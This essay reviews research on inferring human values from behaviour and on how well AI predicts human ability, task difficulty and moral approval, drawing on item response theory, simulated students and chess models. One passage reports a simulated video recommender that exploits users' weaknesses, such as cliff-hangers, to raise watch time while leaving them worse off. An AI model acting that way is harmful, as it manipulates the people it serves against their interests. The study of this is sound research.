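Seeing more of a person's life may not reveal what she values, because an observer can make almost any behaviour look rational by adding enough distinctions to her preferences. In an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Daniel Filan said that a person can care about living a long time and still eat some cake, and that an AI watching her would also see her put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that an AI that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she minds dying in a violent accident but not dying of whatever cake causes.

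### The general result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They write *R* for the reward function, *p* for the planner and π for the policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Like Christiano, they assume that the AI already knows the whole policy. They ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that policy.

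Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the given policy for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Three pairs fit every policy, however complicated it is:

1. The *indifferent* planner returns π whatever the reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the treasurer wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.
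2. The *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, *R*_π, gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this account she is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
3. The *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −*R*_π. On this account everything she does is the worst thing she could do by her own standards.

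Even if the AI finds the right planner *p* and reward function *R*, another pair predicts all the same actions and has the opposite goal. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so −*p* and −*R* together predict the same actions as *p* and *R*. An AI that acted on the second pair would work towards whatever she wants least.

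Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much reward an AI could lose through this ignorance. They define an AI's *regret* as the best total reward it could have achieved minus the total it did achieve. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. In the cake example, the largest regret is 2 and tossing a coin leaves an expected regret of 1, which is exactly the bound. The bound applies to an AI that has no grounds to rule out any reward function, and further assumptions can lower it.

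Some uncertainty remains even if the AI knows how she plans. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and replace her reward *r* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + βE[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is her action, *s*′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen and β is how much she values the next period relative to this one. Whatever Φ adds for reaching a situation, it takes away again when she leaves, so her best policy stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour determines her reward function only up to a term of this kind, even when β and the effects of her actions are known. This is a milder problem, because all these reward functions recommend the same behaviour in the same environment. If β and her beliefs are also unknown, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse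 Reinforcement Learning* adds, her behaviour doesn't determine those either.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation is not enough

The three general-purpose pairs look contrived, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

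1. Given any pair that fits, a program needs only one short extra instruction to produce the policy, namely to apply the planner to the reward function. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. Given the policy, a program needs only a few short instructions to build each of the three contrived pairs.
3. So each of them is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
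4. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes little more than two minus signs, so these two pairs are about equally complex.

What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which instructions like these add at most *c* bits, where *c* seems intuitively small. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

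A few bits can also matter, because each extra bit may halve a pair's probability. So if the true pair were the simplest, we might still find it by preferring simpler pairs. This helps little in telling a goal from its opposite, because which of the two pairs needs the minus signs may depend on whether programmers prefer to write about maximising rewards or minimising costs.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that favouring simplicity would mislead an AI depends on their conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. A reasonable pair would have to record the size of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the pair would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that thousands of years of debate about human rationality have not produced a simple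 way to infer such facts from behaviour.

These considerations show that the true pair is complex, but what matters is how complex it is compared with the simplest pair. If the treasurer's brain consisted of a set of goals and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduced her behaviour might have to include both, and the true pair could then be close to the simplest. But human decisions probably don't work that way. Christiano describes them as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and someone would still have to decide which of those processes count as her goals. The conjecture is plausible, though unproven.

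### When the fruit was out of reach

A fourth possible explanation for the cake is that the treasurer prefers fruit and has no trouble resisting cake, but the only shop open when she leaves work doesn't sell fruit. This also predicts that she will eat cake every evening, but it calls for different help. She would eat fruit if someone left a bowl of it next to the cake, whereas a weak-willed treasurer would go on eating the cake until someone took it away.

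Choices reflect ability as well as preference. The AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warn that in inverse reinforcement learning, an AI that wrongly believes someone can take a certain action may conclude that she strongly values not taking it. Missing information has a similar effect. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has already closed, an AI that assumes she knew may conclude that she wanted a walk.

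*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she can't see a cheaper one with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she can see both will misjudge what she wants. The effect of such errors varies greatly by type. In the most extreme case, her choice is the one she would like least among the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot becomes much more confident that she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

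So knowing what someone could do helps us work out what she values. Suppose the treasurer loses to the mayor at chess every week. Her losses are little evidence of what she wants if she has never beaten anyone as good as the mayor, but if she regularly beats stronger players, she may be letting the mayor win.

Better evidence can rule out the fourth explanation. Christiano's lookup table includes what she would do if there were fruit on the counter, and anyone can run that experiment. If she still eats the cake, the lack of fruit was not the reason, but the first three explanations remain possible.

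### What happens when the model of human error is wrong

An AI cannot avoid the problem by treating every mistake as noise, because real mistakes are often systematic. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are either fully rational or *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that in the standard model, a noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every option before choosing between them at random.

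Steinhardt and Evans simulated the inference for a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of delay, a model that assumed noisy rationality gave a very high probability that Alice did not care about finishing. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

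Testing a model's predictions may not expose such a mistake. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that treats her as enjoying boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how she pursues it could easily do worse. If a shortcut appeared, the first model would fail badly because it would predict that she would carry on with the boring work, but measuring its accuracy when there is no shortcut would not reveal this.

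In another of their examples, even seeing how someone acts in new situations doesn't reveal what he values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if a treatment worked for everyone. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict his behaviour accurately across a wide range of circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values.

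Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that uses information about people to predict their behaviour rather than to serve their preferences. Each day, the system recommended one of 1,000 videos to a user. The chance that the user watched to the end depended equally on how well the video suited their preferences and how well it exploited weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. When a system with full information about the user chose the video they were most likely to finish, they finished it about 77% of the time. When a system chose the video they would most enjoy, they finished it about 46% of the time. But on a scale where zero meant spending the time on something else, the first system left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. The size of the gap depends on the formulas Gorman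 and Armstrong chose, but the simulation shows that a system with full information about a user can still make them worse off.

### How people infer each other's goals

People often work out what others want, and often agree about it, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. On this view, the theorem leaves room for an AI to infer values, but the AI has to get some assumptions from somewhere other than the behaviour itself.

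This works only where the shared assumptions are roughly right, and people don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Gorman and Armstrong add that writing out all the assumptions by hand would be far too complicated.

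*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people infer someone's preference when that person has overlooked an option. The study showed 100 participants the paths that simulated walkers took through three small mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Some walkers didn't realise they could pass through gaps in the walls. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but reached it in only one maze, because the other two required using a gap. An inverse reinforcement learning model that accounted only for rewards confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. A model that also accounted for what the walker had noticed correctly inferred pink, as did 70% of participants. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99% of participants were right.

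The experiment is good evidence that people consider what others think they can do. But participants were told that each walker would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. This strong normative assumption rules out weak will, habit and indifference, so participants had to distinguish preference from perceived ability but not preference from bias.

In ordinary life, people also use what they already know about someone to interpret their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to suspect a mistake. De Font-Reaulx argues that observers can also infer one value from another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is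 sure that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten their health.

Such inferences assume that people's values fit together as means and ends, and that the observer knows something about their beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is nearly harmless. The smoker approves of smoking now but might not endorse it on reflection.

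Another approach is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have that hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have been convinced by his confidence that he does. Her call fits both of these opposite goals, but a programmer who could read her code would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong argues in *normative assumptions need not be complex* that a short rule for finding the part of the code that represents a goal can recover a goal far more complicated than the rule. This requires access to the code and confidence about what each part of it means, and no one can yet read a human brain in this way.

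### Asking the person

The AI could also ask the treasurer whether she would rather eat fruit. Her answer is another piece of behaviour, so the lookup table already contains it, and a planner that ignores every reward function can produce it as easily as the cake-eating. If she says she wishes she could resist the cake, most people would take this as good evidence that she is weak-willed. But to learn anything from her answer, the AI has to assume that she knows what she wants and usually says so.

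That is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality. It is often safe, but not always, because people often don't say what they really want, as Gorman and Armstrong note. They mention that Netflix first relied on users' ratings of DVDs but found it more useful for its business to track what people watched. Ratings and viewing therefore gave different evidence, but viewing wasn't necessarily closer to what users valued, because Netflix's aim was to keep them subscribed.

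People write a great deal about their own and other people's regrets, lapses and excuses. A language model trained on this writing has examples of what people count as a mistake, which a record of what people eat doesn't provide. The model would still rely on normative assumptions, but it could learn them from people without anyone having to list them.

### Learning biases and goals together

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to train a neural network to learn a person's planner and reward function at the same time. They simulated people moving around small grids with rewards in some squares. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by a smaller reward nearby. To score each method, they calculated how much of the person's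 true reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

Without the assumption that the person was any good at getting what she wanted, the network inferred a goal that, when pursued, earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves. A version that started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly predicted only 63.6%, but pursuing the goal it inferred earned 88.5% of the maximum reward. The experiment illustrates the theorem, since the version that predicted behaviour better was worse at inferring values.

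The methods with extra assumptions did fairly well across all the simulated people. Starting from near-perfect planning earned 86.4% of the maximum on average, and learning the planner from grids where the person's goals were already known earned 89.5%. With the same kind of network, assuming that everyone was noisily rational earned 79.7%, and assuming that everyone was perfectly rational earned 67.0%. But the networks planned imprecisely. For a person who planned perfectly, a method with an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the network that had learned from known goals earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

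Both successful methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life. Researchers can sometimes realistically know a person's goals in a task. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving in a game, where researchers can assume that the server wants to win and use the serves to learn about the server's beliefs. They can't assume a goal in the same way for the treasurer's choices at dinner, which have no agreed score.

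### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

If an AI knows how someone goes wrong, her mistakes can help it infer what she values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver joining a line of traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way however much she cared about speed. One who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared about speed enough, and otherwise merged normally. With four equally likely preferences, watching the short-sighted driver supplied about half the information needed to identify hers, compared with less than 1% for the far-sighted driver.

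The same can be true of random mistakes. If the treasurer were perfectly rational, she would eat cake every evening whether she liked it slightly more than fruit or much more. If her choices were noisy, she might eat cake on six evenings out of ten if she liked it slightly more, and on nine if she liked it much more. An AI could then estimate the strength of her preference, provided it knew how noisy her choices were. Otherwise, it couldn't tell a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weak preference with little.

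The benefit depends on having a nearly correct model of her mistakes. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as noisily rational, the inferences could be worse than keeping the original guess. Knowing the right type of bias, even without its exact strength, often worked better than assuming noisy rationality. They simulated all the people because, as they point out, no one has a record of a real person's true reward function to check the answers against.

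How many steps ahead someone plans depends partly on ability, and a researcher can measure it with puzzles that have an agreed goal. An AI that knew how far ahead the treasurer plans could learn more about her values from her budgets, but it would still need other evidence to tell whether she regrets the cake.

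## How well can AI predict what people are able to do?

When a task has an agreed goal, researchers can also check predictions of ability. Much of the evidence comes from exams, because test makers need to know how hard a question is before it counts towards anyone's mark. They usually find out by trying it on real students, and Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that reviewing the results can take several months or even a year. An AI that could predict difficulty from the text of a question would save much of that work. Researchers can test this by comparing an AI's predictions with the students' results.

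### Ability minus difficulty

*Item response theory* turns a record of right and wrong answers into measures of ability and difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty β, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

If the treasurer has an ability of 1 on an accounting exam and her new assistant has an ability of −1, she has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and he has a 27% chance. On a question of difficulty 2, their chances fall to 27% and 5%. Reward models use the same curve, but compare two answers instead of a person and a question.

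As with reward scores, the prediction depends only on the gap, here between a candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. A two-parameter version multiplies this gap by the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If the question of difficulty 0 has a discrimination of 2, the treasurer's chance rises to 88% and her assistant's falls to 12%.

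A question's difficulty can be measured quite precisely if enough students answer it. More than 300 medical students answered each of the US medical licensing questions used in several of the studies below. If half of 300 students get a question right, the standard error of that share is about three percentage points, so noise in the human results can explain only a small part of a model's mistakes in predicting difficulty. The results are also reasonable evidence of ability, since people taking an exam usually have good reason to try.

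### Asking a model directly

The simplest approach is to show a language model a question and ask how hard people will find it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models and more than 4,000 questions from four exams. The researchers gave the models the correct answers and compared each model's difficulty ranking with the ranking from real students. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test.

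The more advanced models' estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale. The models' estimates were also closer to each other than to the students' results, which suggests that the models share a systematic error. Averaging many models therefore has limited benefit. On SAT maths, combining the best 14 models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker ones lowered it.

Li and colleagues blame a "curse of knowledge", in which a system that finds a task trivial misjudges who will fail it. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4% could be solved by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 also did worse than the older and less capable GPT-4.1, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.44.

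This can only be part of the explanation, because some of the weakest models did worst. Llama 2 7B answered about 43% of the questions correctly, and its difficulty estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the students' results. GPT-5 fell behind GPT-4.1 mainly on SAT maths, where its correlation was 0.25 and GPT-4.1's was 0.48. On the medical questions, where the curse should be strongest, GPT-5's correlation of 0.36 was the best of any model. Some knowledge of a subject helps a model judge difficulty, but more knowledge doesn't reliably improve its estimates.

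Wang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Li's, found a similar pattern with newer models. They asked models to sort 1,443 reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, and the recent reasoning models did extremely badly on hard questions. GPT-4.1 again did best among the language models, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about a thousand questions of known difficulty, scored 0.625.

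Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) report a better result in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*. They asked Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, to rate the difficulty of questions from two exams. Its ratings had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.443 on the medical licensing questions and 0.488 on an exam for physician assistants. The licensing questions came from the set that Li and colleagues used, though Xiong and colleagues scored the model on only 201 of them. Squaring 0.443 gives about 0.20, so most of the variation in difficulty remains unexplained. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models get steadily worse at predicting difficulty.

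People don't find it easy to predict how hard test questions will be either. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which expert judges' estimates of difficulty agreed only moderately with measured difficulty.

How researchers ask for a prediction also affects its accuracy. Xiong and colleagues had six freely downloadable models judge which of two questions was harder, then combined the judgments using the formula used in reward models. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, this raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.424 on the licensing questions and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the other exam. One likely reason is that comparing two questions requires less knowledge of how good the candidates are. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most of the benefit.

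Models may also contain better information about difficulty than they give when asked. *Probes* are simple programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the best probe's difficulty rankings for maths competition problems had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own chance of success. Researchers trained the probes on problems with known human difficulty, so the results don't show what a model could predict without such data. The results do suggest that a model's stated estimate is a poor measure of what it has learned about people.

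### Simulated classrooms

Because a question's difficulty depends on who is answering it, another approach is to have a model play many different pupils and count how many answer correctly. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Take Out Your Calculators*, using 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a representative sample of American pupils. For each question, a model played 300 pupils: 75 below the basic level, 105 basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced.

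Acquaye and colleagues used language models to simulate pupils answering questions. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the real share, with coefficients mostly between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the grade. Averaging three models from Google's Gemma family gave correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. When the team instead asked models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, the correlations were close to zero.

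The questions are public, so the models may have seen them during training. But a model that had memorised the pupils' results should have done well when asked for them directly. Acquaye and colleagues also chose the three Gemma models because they had done best on these same questions, which raises the average slightly. Averaging all ten models they tried still gave 0.72 to 0.74.

They also found that models which struggle with maths tend to simulate pupils better. The figures for five of the models show how loose this pattern is:

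| Model | Questions it solves itself | Correlation with real pupils across the three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | above 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 93% | 0.58 to 0.62 |

The Gemma models are weaker at maths than the Qwen models and simulate pupils better, as the curse of knowledge would predict. But Llama 3.1 8B solves about as many questions as Gemma 3 27B and is much worse at simulating pupils, so something other than weaker maths may explain part of the Gemma family's advantage.

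The simulations were also poor at predicting which mistakes pupils make. The most common wrong answer among simulated pupils matched the most common one among real pupils on only about 31 to 47% of questions, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing. A teacher could use such a simulation to estimate how many pupils will get a question about fractions wrong, but not to find out which misunderstanding to correct.

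Role-play worked much less well for Li and colleagues, whose prompts deliberately said little about what a weak student is like. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that how the student is described matters a great deal. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered, and a list of five skills the problems require, such as borrowing from a whole number. They told the model which skills each simulated student had, which allows 32 kinds of student.

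When Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, simulated students without skill profiles, the resulting problem difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real ones. Giving each simulated student a random set of skills raised the correlation to 0.86, and matching the mix of skills among the real students raised it to 0.90. This was the best result among eight versions of the experiment, and the test had only 15 problems. Still, it shows that a capable model can imitate students who fail if it is given precise information about what they can't do. The result also depended partly on experts, who had already worked out which skills the problems require.

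Researchers can also get such profiles from data. In *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, Krishnan and Savelka (2026) sorted British maths students into five types by which questions they got right. Students of one type could explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number bigger, but could not work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. A language model then estimated how each type would answer each question. A formula fitted to these estimates accounted for 69% of the variation in difficulty, compared with 53% for an earlier method. The earlier method used a smaller selection of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

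Simulation added less in Xiong and colleagues' medical study. They had 13 models answer the questions and recorded data such as the probability each model gave to the right answer. Adding these data to the pairwise judgements raised the correlation from 0.425 to 0.447 on one exam and from 0.450 to 0.480 on the other. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance. But the models did not simulate weaker candidates, so the study did not test simulated classrooms.

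### How long a task takes people

Researchers often measure the difficulty of practical work by the time a skilled person needs. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates this time from which AI models succeed and fail at each task, without asking a model anything about people. It calculates each task's difficulty using a two-parameter item response theory model, with AI models in place of students, then compares the difficulties with human completion times for the 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person about 51 minutes.

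On those 170 tasks, this relationship explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Liu and colleagues fitted it to the same tasks, so they also tested it on new puzzles from Cybench, a set drawn from cybersecurity competitions that recorded how long it took before someone first solved each puzzle. BRIDGE's estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time for 92.3% of the puzzles, although R² fell to 0.45. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, when asked directly, got the order of the puzzles roughly right but consistently overestimated the times.

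Liu and colleagues had to leave out every puzzle that no model had solved. If all the models fail at two tasks, the models' results can't show which is harder, so the method is least informative about tasks that people can do and AI can't.

The method also becomes less informative when models succeed at almost everything. In Li and colleagues' exam data, difficulty calculated from the models' right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.13 with human difficulty on the medical questions. More than 90% of the models solved about three-quarters of those questions, leaving few failures to learn from. BRIDGE's tasks range from single computer actions to a day's research work, and the best models of 2025 still failed about half of those that take people one or two hours. As models improve, researchers will need harder tasks to keep the method useful.

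When asked directly how long tasks take people, AI models are fairly good at ranking the tasks but less good at estimating the actual hours. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real software tasks. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, made with full knowledge of the project. Showing the model ten examples with recorded times did not clearly help. The rank correlation fell to 0.39, while the correlation between the logarithms of the times rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48. The model overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

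METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had GPT-5 read records of its staff's work with a coding assistant and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Staff also made 34 of these estimates. GPT-5's were usually longer, but on average within a factor of two to three. No one had timed the work without AI, so the comparison shows only how closely the model agreed with people's guesses.

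### Chess players at every level

Chess provides the best evidence that a model can learn the limits of human skill. A player's rating works much like an ability score in item response theory, with opponents in place of questions. Predicting a player's next move is predicting behaviour rather than ability, but nearly all players are trying to win, so a terrible move usually shows a lack of skill.

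The Maia programs learn from human games to predict the move that a player of a given rating will make, including mistakes. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of Maia on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test excluded opening moves, which a program can easily memorise, and moves that players made when nearly out of time. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of moves and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. A rival, Allie, reached 55.9%, and the new Maia-3 reached 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026) builds on Maia-3 to model players rated above 2500, whereas earlier models of individual players and skill groups aimed at club level. It describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves to date.

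A success rate of 57% is better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the highest possible accuracy in predicting amateurs' moves is far below 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

Move accuracy also doesn't show whether a program can predict how often people blunder. Suppose players of a certain rating find the best move in a position 60% of the time and blunder the other 40%. A program that always predicts the best move will be right as often as any program can be, even if it contains no information about how often these players blunder. A coach would need that information to judge what the players can do. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticizes move accuracy for failing to capture the natural variability of people's decisions.

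Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined what changes inside Maia-2 when it predicts a weaker player's moves. They collected more than a million positions where it predicts a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in its activations. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating.

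Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's final layer to choose the best move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2's earlier layers therefore already contained most of the information needed to find the best move, even when it was predicting a blunder.

This is good evidence against a strict version of the curse of knowledge, because it shows that a system can detect a threat and still predict that a weak player will overlook it. Maia-2's training probably explains why it can do this when many language models struggle. It learned from real players' mistakes, labelled with the players' ratings, whereas developers train general-purpose language models largely to give good answers. Maia-2 is not a superhuman player, so the experiment doesn't show that a far stronger system would predict weak players equally well.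 Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3 and for an engine that beat Stockfish, the usual computer chess champion, but they trained the two networks separately.

### What people could do with more time or more help

All these studies concern people at their present level of skill, mostly working alone on fairly short tasks. They don't test predictions of what the best people could achieve after years of effort. Maia-3 can predict the moves of a player rated 1200 and of one rated 2000, but its predictions don't show which 1200-rated players could reach 2000 with ten years of practice. Similarly, we could use item response theory to estimate the treasurer's current chance of correctly answering a question about refinancing debt, but to predict her chance after five years of training, we would need further evidence about how people learn.

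The studies also don't test predictions about groups working together, and individual abilities alone aren't enough to predict what a group can do. Suppose five accountants each have a 27% chance of solving a problem. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.73^5, or about 79%, but it could be close to 27% if they all lack the same piece of knowledge. The group would also have to recognise the right answer when someone found it. Krishnan and Savelka's types suggest that people often share weaknesses, so assuming independence would probably overestimate a group's ability.

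Liu and colleagues expect completion times to vary more between people as tasks get longer, which would make predictions about long projects more uncertain. A prediction of how long a typical engineer needs for a two-hour task may therefore be of little use in estimating what an exceptional engineer could do in a year.

The evidence supports calling human ability easy to predict only in some conditions. Predictions can be very good, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.9 at best, when a model has records of people succeeding and failing at similar tasks or a precise description of what they can and can't do. When researchers simply ask a general-purpose model how hard people will find an exam question, the correlation is usually below 0.5, even if the model can answer the question correctly. We don't yet know whether AI can predict the outer limits of human ability.

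## How well can AI predict what people approve of?

An AI's score at predicting approval means little until we know how closely people's ratings agree. Unlike an exam question, which has a correct answer even if no student finds it, a rating of approval only records what someone thinks. If two council members disagree about the treasurer's draft budget, further measurement won't show that the one who approved of it was wrong.

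### A near-perfect correlation

In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate 464 short moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The bad deeds in these scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, and the match held across ages and genders. Some researchers concluded that language models might replace human participants in studies like these.

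In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios and four models. They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. Participants rated either the original scenarios or reworded versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). On the original wording, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's ratings were between 0.97 and 0.99.

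These correlations are easier to achieve than they look. People rated 16 of the original actions 2.4 or higher on average, and the other 14 about −2 or lower. A rule that scored every good deed +1 and every bad deed −1 would have correlated at 0.99 with the human averages, even though it would score whipping a pony the same as shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage. So the results show that the models could tell good deeds from bad ones, but not that they could make finer distinctions.

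### Changing "shame" to "shave"

The reworded scenarios were a harder test. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each one, or sometimes a single letter, so that the text looked almost the same but meant something different.

| Change to the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
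| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| "Took a shortcut" → "ran" on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescued a kitten from a tree → a tree from a kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The human average crossed zero in eight scenarios and GPT-4o-mini's in none. The models' correlations with people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Centaur, one of the four models, is Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, but it did no better than Llama without that training.

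Some of the reworded scenarios are very odd, such as one where a person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito" and another where a man blocks his wife from leaving Earth. People's ratings usually varied more on the reworded scenarios, so an average rating near zero may partly reflect confusion. A model might also read "shave" as a misprint of "shame", although the instructions warned that strange wording was not an error. But GPT-4o-mini also rated an ordinary scenario, running in a marathon in order to win, about as harshly as cheating.

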